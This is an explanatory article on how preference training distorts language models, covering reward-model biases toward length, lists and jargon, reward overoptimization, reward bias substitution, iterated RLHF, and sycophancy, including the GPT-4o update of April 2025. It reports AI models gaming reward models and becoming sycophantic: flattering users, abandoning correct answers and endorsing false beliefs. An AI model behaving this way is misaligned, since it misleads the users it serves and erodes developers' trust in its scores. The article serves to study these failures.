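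Many questions mix facts and values. Whether to cancel student debt, for example, depends partly on whether it would raise inflation and partly on whether it would be fair. A reward model gives the whole answer a single score, and a standard training run uses the same β for every prompt. A β small enough to make the model reliable about Australia's capital can therefore also make it one-sided about student debt, even if raters were almost evenly divided.

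## Why do reward models depart from what raters prefer?

Even when the reward model predicts raters perfectly, training can turn a slim majority preference among raters into near-unanimity in the language model's answers. Real reward models also make mistakes, and training pushes the language model towards whatever they overrate. Some mistakes come from patterns in the preference data, and others from the language model that developers turned into the reward model. Some matter only once training produces answers unlike those that raters compared.

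### Length, lists and jargon

Suppose the winning answers in a dataset are usually longer than the losing ones. Raters may like length itself, or they may want more information, which takes more words to convey. If raters only wanted information, a reward model that learns to reward length will overrate padded answers.

To separate such cues from quality, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove the exaggeration. These two rewrites formed a pair, so side effects of rewriting could not explain a preference for one of them. In the jargon example, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis".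 For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority vote counted as the human preference.

Four open reward models, all trained on the same collection of preference data, disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Some of this disagreement is noise in the human votes, because three other people would not always have reached the same verdict. The rate also varied widely between features. Models picked the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists about as much, so models and people disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance.

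Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated the correlation between each feature and a response being chosen, on a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 means no relationship. Averaged over the five features, it was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people, so people on average mildly disliked the exaggerated features that the reward models favoured.

The training data explain part of the difference. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer had a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time. New judges and the reward models also favoured lists, so this is content transmission. An answer with jargon won 54.4% of the time against one without. Such a small lead could arise because experts use technical terms and also give better answers. The reward models apparently learned to score jargon itself higher, although the new judges did not want it when nothing else changed. This is procedural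 distortion, even though it started from a real pattern in the labels.

The judges were newly recruited people in the United States and Britain, so a difference in taste between them and the original raters could explain some of the conflict. It can't easily explain the result on vagueness. Vagueness correlated with human choices about as strongly in the training data as among the new judges, yet the reward models favoured vague answers much more than people did. The training labels therefore don't directly explain this preference. A vague answer often touches on many aspects of a question, and the reward models may have learned to reward coverage.

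A cue can affect a reward model even when it is rare in the preference data. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, took a preference dataset and deleted every example containing the format they were studying, either lists or bold text. They then added a few pairs of answers that differed only in that format, and always labelled the formatted answer the winner. The table shows how often the resulting reward model chose the formatted answer in 200 new pairs of the same kind.

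| Share of added pairs | Chooses the list | Chooses the bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.35% | 74% | 66% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88% |

Even 0.70% amounts to about 500 pairs at most. The added labels favoured the format every time and nothing in the rest of the data contradicted them, but the reward model did not exaggerate this preference. Its own was weaker. It was passing on a preference that very few labels expressed, so a few careless or like-minded raters could give a reward model a preference that the other raters do not share. The 57.5% for bold text without any added pairs is harder to explain, because the data contained no bold text. With 200 test pairs, it is close to what chance could produce, but it might also come from the starting model.

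The choice of rater also affects formatting. Zhang and colleagues found that both people and GPT-4 tend to choose longer answers with more lists and bold text, but GPT-4's preferences are typically stronger. GPT-4 also favours emojis and links, while people do not. A developer who replaces human raters with GPT-4 will therefore tend to get a more heavily formatted model, because training passes on GPT-4's preferences.

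The training algorithm affects how much of a reward model's format bias reaches the finished model. Zhang and colleagues trained the same language model in several ways, using one reward model that was biased towards lists and bold text. In ordinary DPO, the reward model labelled answers to 60,000 prompts once, before training. In iterative DPO, the language model wrote new answers in three rounds of 20,000 prompts, and the reward model labelled each new batch. One round of iterative DPO produced about as much formatting as ordinary DPO did with all 60,000 prompts, and further rounds added more. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, also produced more formatting than ordinary DPO.

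The reward model was the same in each case, so the difference comes from the training procedure. Adding a list is easier than improving an answer's content, and a model that keeps receiving scores for its own new answers has more opportunities to learn to add lists. The iterative version also reset the starting model after each round, which let the model drift further, so part of the difference may come from stronger optimization.

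### Values that come with the starting model

Two reward models can also disagree when they have learned from the same labels. Christian and colleagues trained Llama- and Gemma-based reward models on identical data, and the models ended up with different values. The researchers had first noticed this pattern in ten leading public reward models. They had each of the ten score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 prompts, half asking for something good, such as the greatest thing ever, and half for something bad. They then looked up the scores of words that psychologists had classed as agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", which concern individual goals, or communion words, such as "love" and "family", which concern relationships.

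On the positive prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the negative prompts the pattern reversed, as we would expect if the scores reflect values and not just familiarity with certain words. The differences were medium-sized by the usual statistical standard.

Llama-based models scored agency words highly only in comparison with Gemma-based models. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models had an average of five communion words and no agency words. Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, so communion words were still more common at the top of their list. The results were less clear on a second word list, which covered five moral concerns. Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher than Llama-based ones did, but on both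 the positive and the negative prompts.

Public reward models differ in their data and training as well as in their starting models, so Christian and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the starting models themselves. They found it in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma chat models give to these words, and in the pretrained versions, before any tuning. They also used DPO's method of recovering a reward from two models to work out which reward would turn a Gemma chat model into a Llama one. For the question about the greatest thing ever, that reward favoured "Freedom" over "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

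In the researchers' own training runs, which used between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons, more data narrowed the gap between the two families whichever dataset it came from. As training went on, the Gemma version raised its scores for words like "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors", while the Llama version raised its scores for words like "families" and lowered them for "accuracy".

About 100,000 comparisons brought Llama and Gemma close together, but that number doesn't hold generally. Qwen was one exception, and a pair of public reward models, one built from Llama and one from Gemma, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers had used a method designed to preserve the starting model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its values. Christian and colleagues trained only a small set of parameters added to each model, a common technique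 that needs less computation. Training every parameter might have erased more of what the reward models inherited. Their tests also used mainly one-word answers, so they don't show how large the difference would be in a chatbot's full replies.

This difference comes from pretraining, so it is neither transmission nor distortion, but the optimization that follows can enlarge it. In the exact solution, the language model's own lean affects only the starting probabilities, while the reward model's lean affects the reward, which training divides by β. If the reward model scores "freedom" just 0.1 above "love" because of its pretraining, the odds of "freedom" over "love" rise by a factor of 1.1 at β = 1 but 7.4 at β = 0.05. Lowering β therefore makes the language model depend less on its own starting lean and more on the reward model's. According to Zhang and colleagues, the usual advice is to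 build both from the same base model, in which case the two leans may well point the same way.

### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

A reward model can be accurate on ordinary answers and still fail under optimization. Gans gives an example with three possible answers, whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The starting model gives each of the first two 49% of the time and the worst one 2% of the time. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature. Only the worst answer has this feature, and has it fully, so the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The exact solution gives these results.

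| | Good answer | Middling answer | Worst answer | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.82 |
| β = 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.47 |

The reward looks reliable on the starting model's answers, because it ranks the good answer above the middling one and the worst one rarely appears. Moderate optimization therefore improves the model. Strong optimization shifts the model toward the rare answer that the reward model overrates, and quality falls below where it started. Researchers call this overoptimization and often cite Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

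*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to measure the effect carefully in language models. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of raters. This "gold" model compared pairs of answers and always marked the one it scored higher as the winner. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized language models against each proxy and scored the answers with the gold model.

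A gold reward model labelled all the data in this experiment, and its score was the correct standard by definition. The labels therefore contained no human bias, errors or disagreements, and they never favoured the worse answer. Any gap between the gold score and the score of the proxy trained on those labels must come from how the proxy learned and how strongly training optimized against it. As optimization increased, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. This divergence is almost entirely a distortion introduced by the procedure.

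The curves followed simple formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and let a and b be constants that depend on the proxy. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but their β is not the weight of the KL penalty.) The gain in gold score was

best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

In both formulas, a describes the early gains and b describes how quickly they erode. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it held when they tested it on up to 60,000.

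Larger proxies had a smaller b, and more data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. The KL penalty did less than its usual justification suggests, because the gold score at any given distance was the same with or without it. The penalty therefore worked like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

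One suggested reason for the gap is ordinary noise. If the proxy's score is the gold score plus random error, picking the highest-scoring answers favors those whose errors happen to be high. If the errors vary as much as the gold scores, only half of the apparent gain is real. But under simple assumptions about the noise, the gold score still rises with the proxy score, so noise alone can't explain the fall in the gold score. The other suggested reason is that optimization produces answers unlike the training examples. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

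The experiment can't show everything that goes wrong with human raters. Gao and colleagues point out that people sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want, an error a gold model can't capture. The gold and proxy models were also built the same way, so they may share errors that the gold score would never reveal.

A flawed reward does not always make quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding a constant to every score makes the reward inaccurate without changing which answer scores highest. It also cites an analysis in which quality can improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the reward model misjudges the answers that optimization favours.

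### Overoptimization since 2022

Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments as the standard. Win rates also declined when training moved models far from their starting point, and the reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well. DPO still learns an implicit reward from a limited set of pairs, and that reward can be wrong about new answers. Smaller models, and models held closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

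The exploited feature can be very specific. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model's internal activity looked clearly different for overoptimized answers than for normal ones. The paper proposes feeding this activity to the reward model during training so that the scores can adapt.

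The safe amount of optimization depends on how much preference data the developer has, a relationship that Gao and colleagues could not pin down. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, returned to it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They first proved a ceiling on the true gain in a simplified setting:

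gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here M is the number of comparisons, K is the largest KL divergence allowed, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to the prompt. The smaller of K and the logarithm sets the ceiling. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), further optimization has no more information to use and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

The ceiling rises slowly as comparisons are added. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%. In the experiments, the best gold score that best-of-N selection could reach followed the predicted curve closely, including when random noise changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxies, however, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well. The theory also assumes that knowing the true reward of one answer doesn't help predict the reward of another, whereas real reward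 models generalize between similar answers. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted existing answers, and have not tested their law with human raters or by training a language model.

### A length penalty that made answers overconfident

When developers notice that a reward model overrates some feature, they often subtract a penalty for it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such penalties in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning against a public reward model, with no length penalty, a moderate one or a strong one, and repeated each run four times.

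Increasing the penalty shortened responses from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its confidence predicted less accurately whether its answers were correct. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Scores on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have concluded that the penalty worked. The same training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

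Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Features that a reward model overrates tend to be correlated, so training that suppresses one can still reinforce the others. A length penalty discourages expressions of doubt because they take extra words, and reward models tend to favor confidence. This explains the rise in confidence better than it explains the loss of accuracy, which was much larger. Accuracy may also have fallen because shorter answers left the model less room to work things out. Either way, the brevity is a preference passed on from the developer. The rest is procedural distortion, because neither the developer nor the raters asked for more confident mistakes.

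Such side effects are hard to detect with the usual tests, which run the corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated this way can distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer. Their proof describes four cases that have identical test results and differ only in the language model's starting point, but optimization leads to a different outcome in each. Developers can tell the outcomes apart by optimizing against the corrected reward and checking the resulting answers for several biases at once. The researchers surveyed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough evidence to tell the outcomes apart.

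They also re-examined a published method that adjusts scores to remove the influence of length. Across a pool of answers to many prompts, the method cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But optimization chooses between answers to the same prompt, and among those, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction. In three of the four, length had a stronger influence than before.

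Bharadwaj and colleagues encountered a milder version of the problem when they retrained their reward models on extra pairs in which the losing answer had an exaggerated feature. Conflict with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon. But for lists, where the reward models had already matched people well, conflict rose from 12.6% to 17.3% because the correction had removed a preference that people held.

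### Does retraining the reward model help?

Developers can try to fix a reward model that fails on new answers by having raters judge those answers and then retraining it. Iterated RLHF alternates this retraining with updates to the language model. Using their formula, Gao and colleagues estimated that if training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, and each round behaves like a fresh start, the gold score improves by b × d × log k. Four rounds would add about 1.4 × b × d. This improvement comes entirely from reducing the erosion that b describes. Retraining would not reduce the part of the gap that comes from ordinary noise.

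Experiments partly support this. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) found that overoptimization tended to decrease from round to round in a simulated benchmark, as the reward models came closer to the true preferences. With some ways of starting each round, however, the language model often failed to recover from early overoptimization. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that retraining slows overoptimization but helps less with each round.

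These results don't contradict those of Zhang and colleagues, whose iterative training made format bias worse but used the same reward model throughout. Their language model wrote new answers in every round, but no rater judged them, so nothing could correct the reward model's mistake. New answers help when raters judge them, but if the raters themselves like lists, the retrained reward model will still favor lists.

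Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining the reward model can backfire even when the new judgments are accurate. The language model's answers become the reward model's next training data, so each update to the language model also influences future scores. Standard training ignores this influence and treats the current reward model as fixed. According to their analysis, the language model can then settle on poor answers that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those answers can reinforce the error. They call this alignment collapse. Their correction adds a term to the reward that penalizes answers the reward model currently overrates.

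In a simulation where the true value of every action was known, standard training first approached the best action and then drifted away from it, while the corrected version converged on it. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true values, and a larger reward model often improved standard training considerably. This may be why Wolf and colleagues' benchmark showed improvement instead of collapse.

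The evidence from language models is thinner. Gauthier and colleagues trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters for 500 rounds, using a reward model in which only the final layer could change. Another copy of Llama simulated the raters. On 817 questions, a judge model preferred the corrected version to the standard one in 63% of the comparisons that were not ties. That version calculated its correction from the simulated raters' true preferences, which a developer would not have. A practical version, which estimated the correction from changes in the reward model's scores, won 55% of the comparisons that were not ties, but nearly half of all its comparisons were ties. These results suggest that the correction is useful, but they don't show that the standard model's answers got worse over the rounds.

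## Is sycophancy taught by raters or produced by optimization?

Sycophancy means agreeing with a user's stated or implied belief even when it is false. Raters reward it to some extent, but many models are already sycophantic before preference optimization begins. Optimization can then increase or reduce it. Even when raters mostly prefer responses that correct the user, optimization can produce a model that agrees with the user almost every time.

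### What raters rewarded in 2023

The idea that raters teach models to agree owes much to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and found that the chatbots praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

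To see whether raters had encouraged sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from an Anthropic dataset of helpfulness judgments. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user. A simple statistical model using those features predicted the rater's choice correctly about 71% of the time, roughly as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

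Strong optimization can amplify even a preference that small, but it also amplifies the preference for truth, so the outcome depends on which preference is stronger for a given prompt.

The researchers also used 266 common misconceptions to test whether Claude 2's reward model favored agreement over truth. It scored a convincing answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. This may partly reflect a bias toward more detailed answers, because the bare corrections gave no explanation. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

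Human raters also usually preferred the explained corrections, and they too were less reliable on harder misconceptions. The raters hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up, so some probably chose the agreeing answer because it convinced them. The test was demanding because each agreeing answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

Optimizing against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-N selection with up to 32 candidates made answers less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model became more likely to repeat these misattributions and to tailor feedback to the user's tastes. The algorithm may not explain the difference, because the two experiments also used different starting models and prompts.

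Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that pretraining and SFT probably contribute as well. They also argued that training against a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have removed it. In another test, they told a model to be sycophantic and used best-of-N to select from 4,096 of its answers to each of the hardest misconceptions. The answer the reward model scored highest was still sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for a judge that always preferred the truth. In roughly half of these cases, a truthful answer was available but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher.

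### Sycophancy before preference optimization

An earlier Anthropic study, by Perez and colleagues in 2022, cast doubt on the idea that RLHF causes sycophancy. Each prompt contained a user's short biography and stated opinion, and the model had to choose between two answers. According to *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size*, a 2023 forum post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, larger models agreed with the user much more often, even before any RLHF, and the number of RLHF steps made little difference.

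The post disputes that last result. Such a prompt gives a pretrained model no evidence that the assistant in the dialogue shares the user's views, so a strong tendency to agree would be surprising. When nostalgebraist ran one of the tests on OpenAI's pretrained models, davinci agreed with the user only 53.7% of the time and davinci-002 only 53.5%. Two later tuned models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were clearly sycophantic.

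Readers of the post looked for an explanation. One asked whether the post had averaged probabilities instead of counting the questions on which agreement was more likely, as the original study did, but counting made little difference. Another noticed that the prompts ended differently. Correcting this raised davinci's rate to 56.7% and lowered davinci-002's to 52.6%. A third wondered whether Anthropic's zero-step model had already learned to imitate a polite assistant, although the paper's wording suggested otherwise. Pretraining data may also matter, because people mostly agree with one another on some websites and mostly argue on others.

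*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) argues that studies disagree partly because they measure different behaviours. It tests 13 versions of models from five families, from pretrained to finished, on multiple-choice questions. In one condition, a claim such as "I think the answer is B" came before the question. Every pretrained model moved towards the claimed answer. Finished models ranked sources by influence almost exactly as their pretrained versions did, with a professor's claim, for example, having more effect than one from a stranger who was usually wrong. Much of this movement isn't deference, because mentioning B as one of the options had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement.

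In the other condition, the user objected after the model had answered correctly, without giving a reason or naming an alternative. The pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Most finished models gave up more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly, and some gave up many that they had held firmly. Preference optimization was not always responsible. In the Tülu 3 family, the SFT version gave up correct answers most often and DPO reduced the problem, while in OLMo 2 the problem grew at every stage.

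Yao and colleagues also explain why a tuned model can look less sycophantic than it is. Later training made the models much more confident in their answers, so a user's claim changed fewer answers even when it shifted their probabilities just as much. This confidence also makes wrong answers harder to correct.

Another stage-by-stage study, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), ran three sycophancy tests on three open models. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses. On the opinion test, 50% is neutral.

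| Test | Model | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference optimization | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sharing the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
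| Protecting the user's self-image | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference optimization raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. SFT had a much larger effect on how often models protected the user's self-image, for example by validating feelings or avoiding direct advice. OLMo 3's largest late increase, 11.7 points on the opinion test, came after preference optimization, during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The pretrained models gave up correct answers far more often here than in Yao and colleagues' experiment, probably because the simulated users escalated from a simple objection to arguments and citations.

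These results make it unlikely that preference optimization is the main source of sycophancy in these three models. They are weaker evidence about what raters like, because a model that already agrees with the user's opinion 92% of the time has little room to become more sycophantic, whatever the reward. Yang and colleagues also looked at a pattern of internal activity that tracks agreement with the user. In all three families, the preferred answers activated it more than the rejected ones did. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that DPO can also pass on sycophancy through pairs that look neutral.

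Earlier raters may have influenced SFT as well. Yang and colleagues point out that much of the SFT data came from leading chatbots that had been through preference optimization. A model that imitates those chatbots can acquire their raters' preferences. Recent web text also contains many chatbot conversations, so even a newly pretrained model may show this influence. This objection applies less to the models in the 2022 Anthropic study because they predate ChatGPT's popularity.

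### How votes become a reward for agreement

The formula that Shapira and colleagues derived for any trait can also be written as a covariance. Let g be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Optimization then changes the rate of agreement by

Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

The covariance, taken over the starting model's answers, is positive if agreeing answers tend to have larger values of exp(r/β). Agreement then becomes more common. If optimization is weak, exp(r/β) is close to a straight line and the change is approximately

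p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting) / β

where p is the starting rate of agreement. Shapira and colleagues call the difference in parentheses the mean reward gap.

To connect the gap to raters, they take pairs in which one answer agrees and the other corrects, and for each pair convert the share of raters who choose the agreeing answer into log-odds. Their bias statistic, B, averages these log-odds, weighting each answer by how often the starting model gives it. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the reward model learns the preferences perfectly, B equals the mean reward gap. If either assumption fails, a positive B still guarantees a positive gap as long as B is large compared with the reward model's errors on these pairs. A small positive B doesn't guarantee a positive gap, and they construct an example with four answers in which the gap is negative.

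B depends on how lopsided the votes are as well as how often agreement wins. Suppose nine-tenths of the agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the remaining tenth win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of the votes overall, but B is about −0.09 because log-odds give so much weight to the answers that almost always lose. Raters can therefore choose agreement more often than not and still produce a reward that favours correction on average.

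B could be positive both for users who hold a view and for users who reject it, so a positive B doesn't mean that raters favour one side of an issue. If it is positive for both groups, the reward model would learn that agreeing is good. Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that the problem is worse when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the answers, since that person is more likely to share the belief in it.

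### How often do reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap in three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's earlier one. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones and compared the two groups' average scores.

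These reward models gave the correction a higher average score on most prompts, but favoured agreement on roughly 30% to 40%. The larger models did no better than the smallest. The models favoured agreement slightly more often when the user asked "Are you sure?" than when the user suggested an answer. Best-of-N selection then moved behaviour towards whichever response the reward model favoured.

The researchers measured the tilt on one model's answers and applied best-of-N to another's, so the tilt generalizes from one model to another. But they used the same reward model to measure the tilt and to select the best-of-N answers, so it is unsurprising that the results matched in direction. A public chatbot trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the SFT model it came from, but it was a ready-made model, so this comparison doesn't show that the measured tilt was the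 cause.

The 30% to 40% figure is also uncertain. The researchers got agreeing answers by instructing a model to support the user and never mention that the user might be wrong, and correcting answers by telling it to put accuracy first. They acknowledge that the reward models may have been responding to an encouraging or confident style, and they did not control for length. Some prompts also contained no false belief. One of the three prompts they sampled at random asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue.

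More importantly, these experiments measured reward models, not raters. Reward models sometimes favour features that people dislike, so a reward model's bias towards agreement doesn't prove that B was positive among the people who supplied the comparisons.

### When optimization reverses the raters' preference

Shapira and colleagues write that optimization pressure "can amplify but does not create these biases", and conclude that the source must be the learned reward. This is true in the sense that if every answer had the same reward, the covariance would be zero and optimization would change nothing. But their appendix describes a reversal like the one in the student debt example, where a few rare, high-scoring answers outweigh the rest. A sycophancy example shows how much this limits the claim.

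Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false belief half the time and corrects it the other half. Every correcting answer gets a reward of 0.5. Nine in ten agreeing answers get 0, and the tenth gets 2, perhaps because it is unusually warm and well argued. The agreeing answers average 0.2, so the mean reward gap between agreeing and correcting is −0.3.

The average of exp(r/β) is exp(0.5/β) for correcting answers and 0.9 + 0.1 × exp(2/β) for agreeing ones.

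At β = 2, or 1/β = 0.5:

- correcting: exp(0.25) = 1.284
- agreeing: 0.9 + 0.1 × exp(1) = 1.172

At β = 0.2, or 1/β = 5:

- correcting: exp(2.5) = 12.2
- agreeing: 0.9 + 0.1 × exp(10) = 2,203.5

Since the starting model agrees half the time, the new rate of agreement is the average for agreeing responses divided by the sum of the averages for agreeing and disagreeing responses. The rate falls to 47.7% at β = 2 and rises to 99.5% at β = 0.2.

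| | Correcting | Agreeing, scores 0 | Agreeing, scores 2 | All agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| β = 2 | 52.3% | 36.6% | 11.1% | 47.7% |
| β = 0.2 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | 99.4% | 99.5% |

The reversal occurs just below β = 1. The weak-optimization formula is fairly accurate at β = 2, where it predicts 46.3%. At β = 0.2 it predicts 12.5% and gets even the direction wrong.

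If the reward model is accurate, these scores also predict how raters vote. The ordinary agreeing answers beat a correction 38% of the time and the rare ones 82%, so agreement wins only 42% of the votes overall. B is −0.3, which means that by Shapira and colleagues' measure the raters are biased against sycophancy. Yet strong optimization makes the model sycophantic almost every time. The claim that optimization only amplifies a bias therefore holds for the bias towards particular high-scoring answers, but not for a bias towards agreement in general.

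Reversing every label changes the sign of all the scores, so correcting answers score −0.5, most agreeing answers still score 0 and the rare ones score −2. At β = 2, agreement now rises to 54.6% instead of falling, as expected under content transmission. At β = 0.2, it rises to 92%. Agreement therefore becomes much more common at this lower β whether raters prefer one set of answers or the opposite, as expected under procedural distortion. The labels still determine which agreeing answers the model gives. It gives the rare, high-scoring ones with the original labels and the ordinary ones with the reversed labels.

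A developer who tests best-of-N selection only at small N could easily miss the danger. With the original scores, selection cuts agreement from 50% to 23% at N = 4 but raises it to 81% at N = 32. Shapira and colleagues' experiments showed no such reversal on average. However, the scores for three sampled prompts were skewed to different degrees, so reversals may still have occurred on individual prompts.

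If raters really choose the rare answers 82% of the time, the model has learned something raters like, even though most of them prefer a correction to an ordinary agreeing answer. The answers that fooled some of Sharma and colleagues' raters were of this rare kind. If the reward model has overrated the rare answers, their high score is a distortion introduced by the procedure.

Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty on agreeing answers that is just large enough to stop agreement from increasing. For an agreeing average of m₁ and a correcting average of m₀, the penalty is β × log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative. In the example, the penalty would be zero at β = 2 and about 1.04 at β = 0.2, even though the raters' preferences are the same. The penalty at β = 0.2 would return the rate of agreement to 50%, but nearly all of the agreeing answers would still be the rare, persuasive kind. The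 method also needs a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and optimization could exploit the detector's mistakes. They have not tried the method in training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released model followed a change in its feedback. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

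OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later gave a fuller account. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed, among other things, how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

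This account fits content transmission in one respect. Users were a new group of raters, and those in a small trial before release seemed to like the model. They were also judging answers to their own prompts, the situation in which Shapira and colleagues expect the most sycophancy. But some users may have liked the model for its warmth rather than its agreement with false beliefs.

The weight given to each reward, which is part of the procedure, also matters. Suppose the main reward scores a correction 1 point above an agreeing answer, while the user-feedback reward scores the agreeing answer 2 points higher. If user feedback has a weight of 20%, the combined reward favours the correction by 0.4 points. At 40%, it favours agreement by 0.2 points, even though the people giving feedback and their preferences haven't changed.

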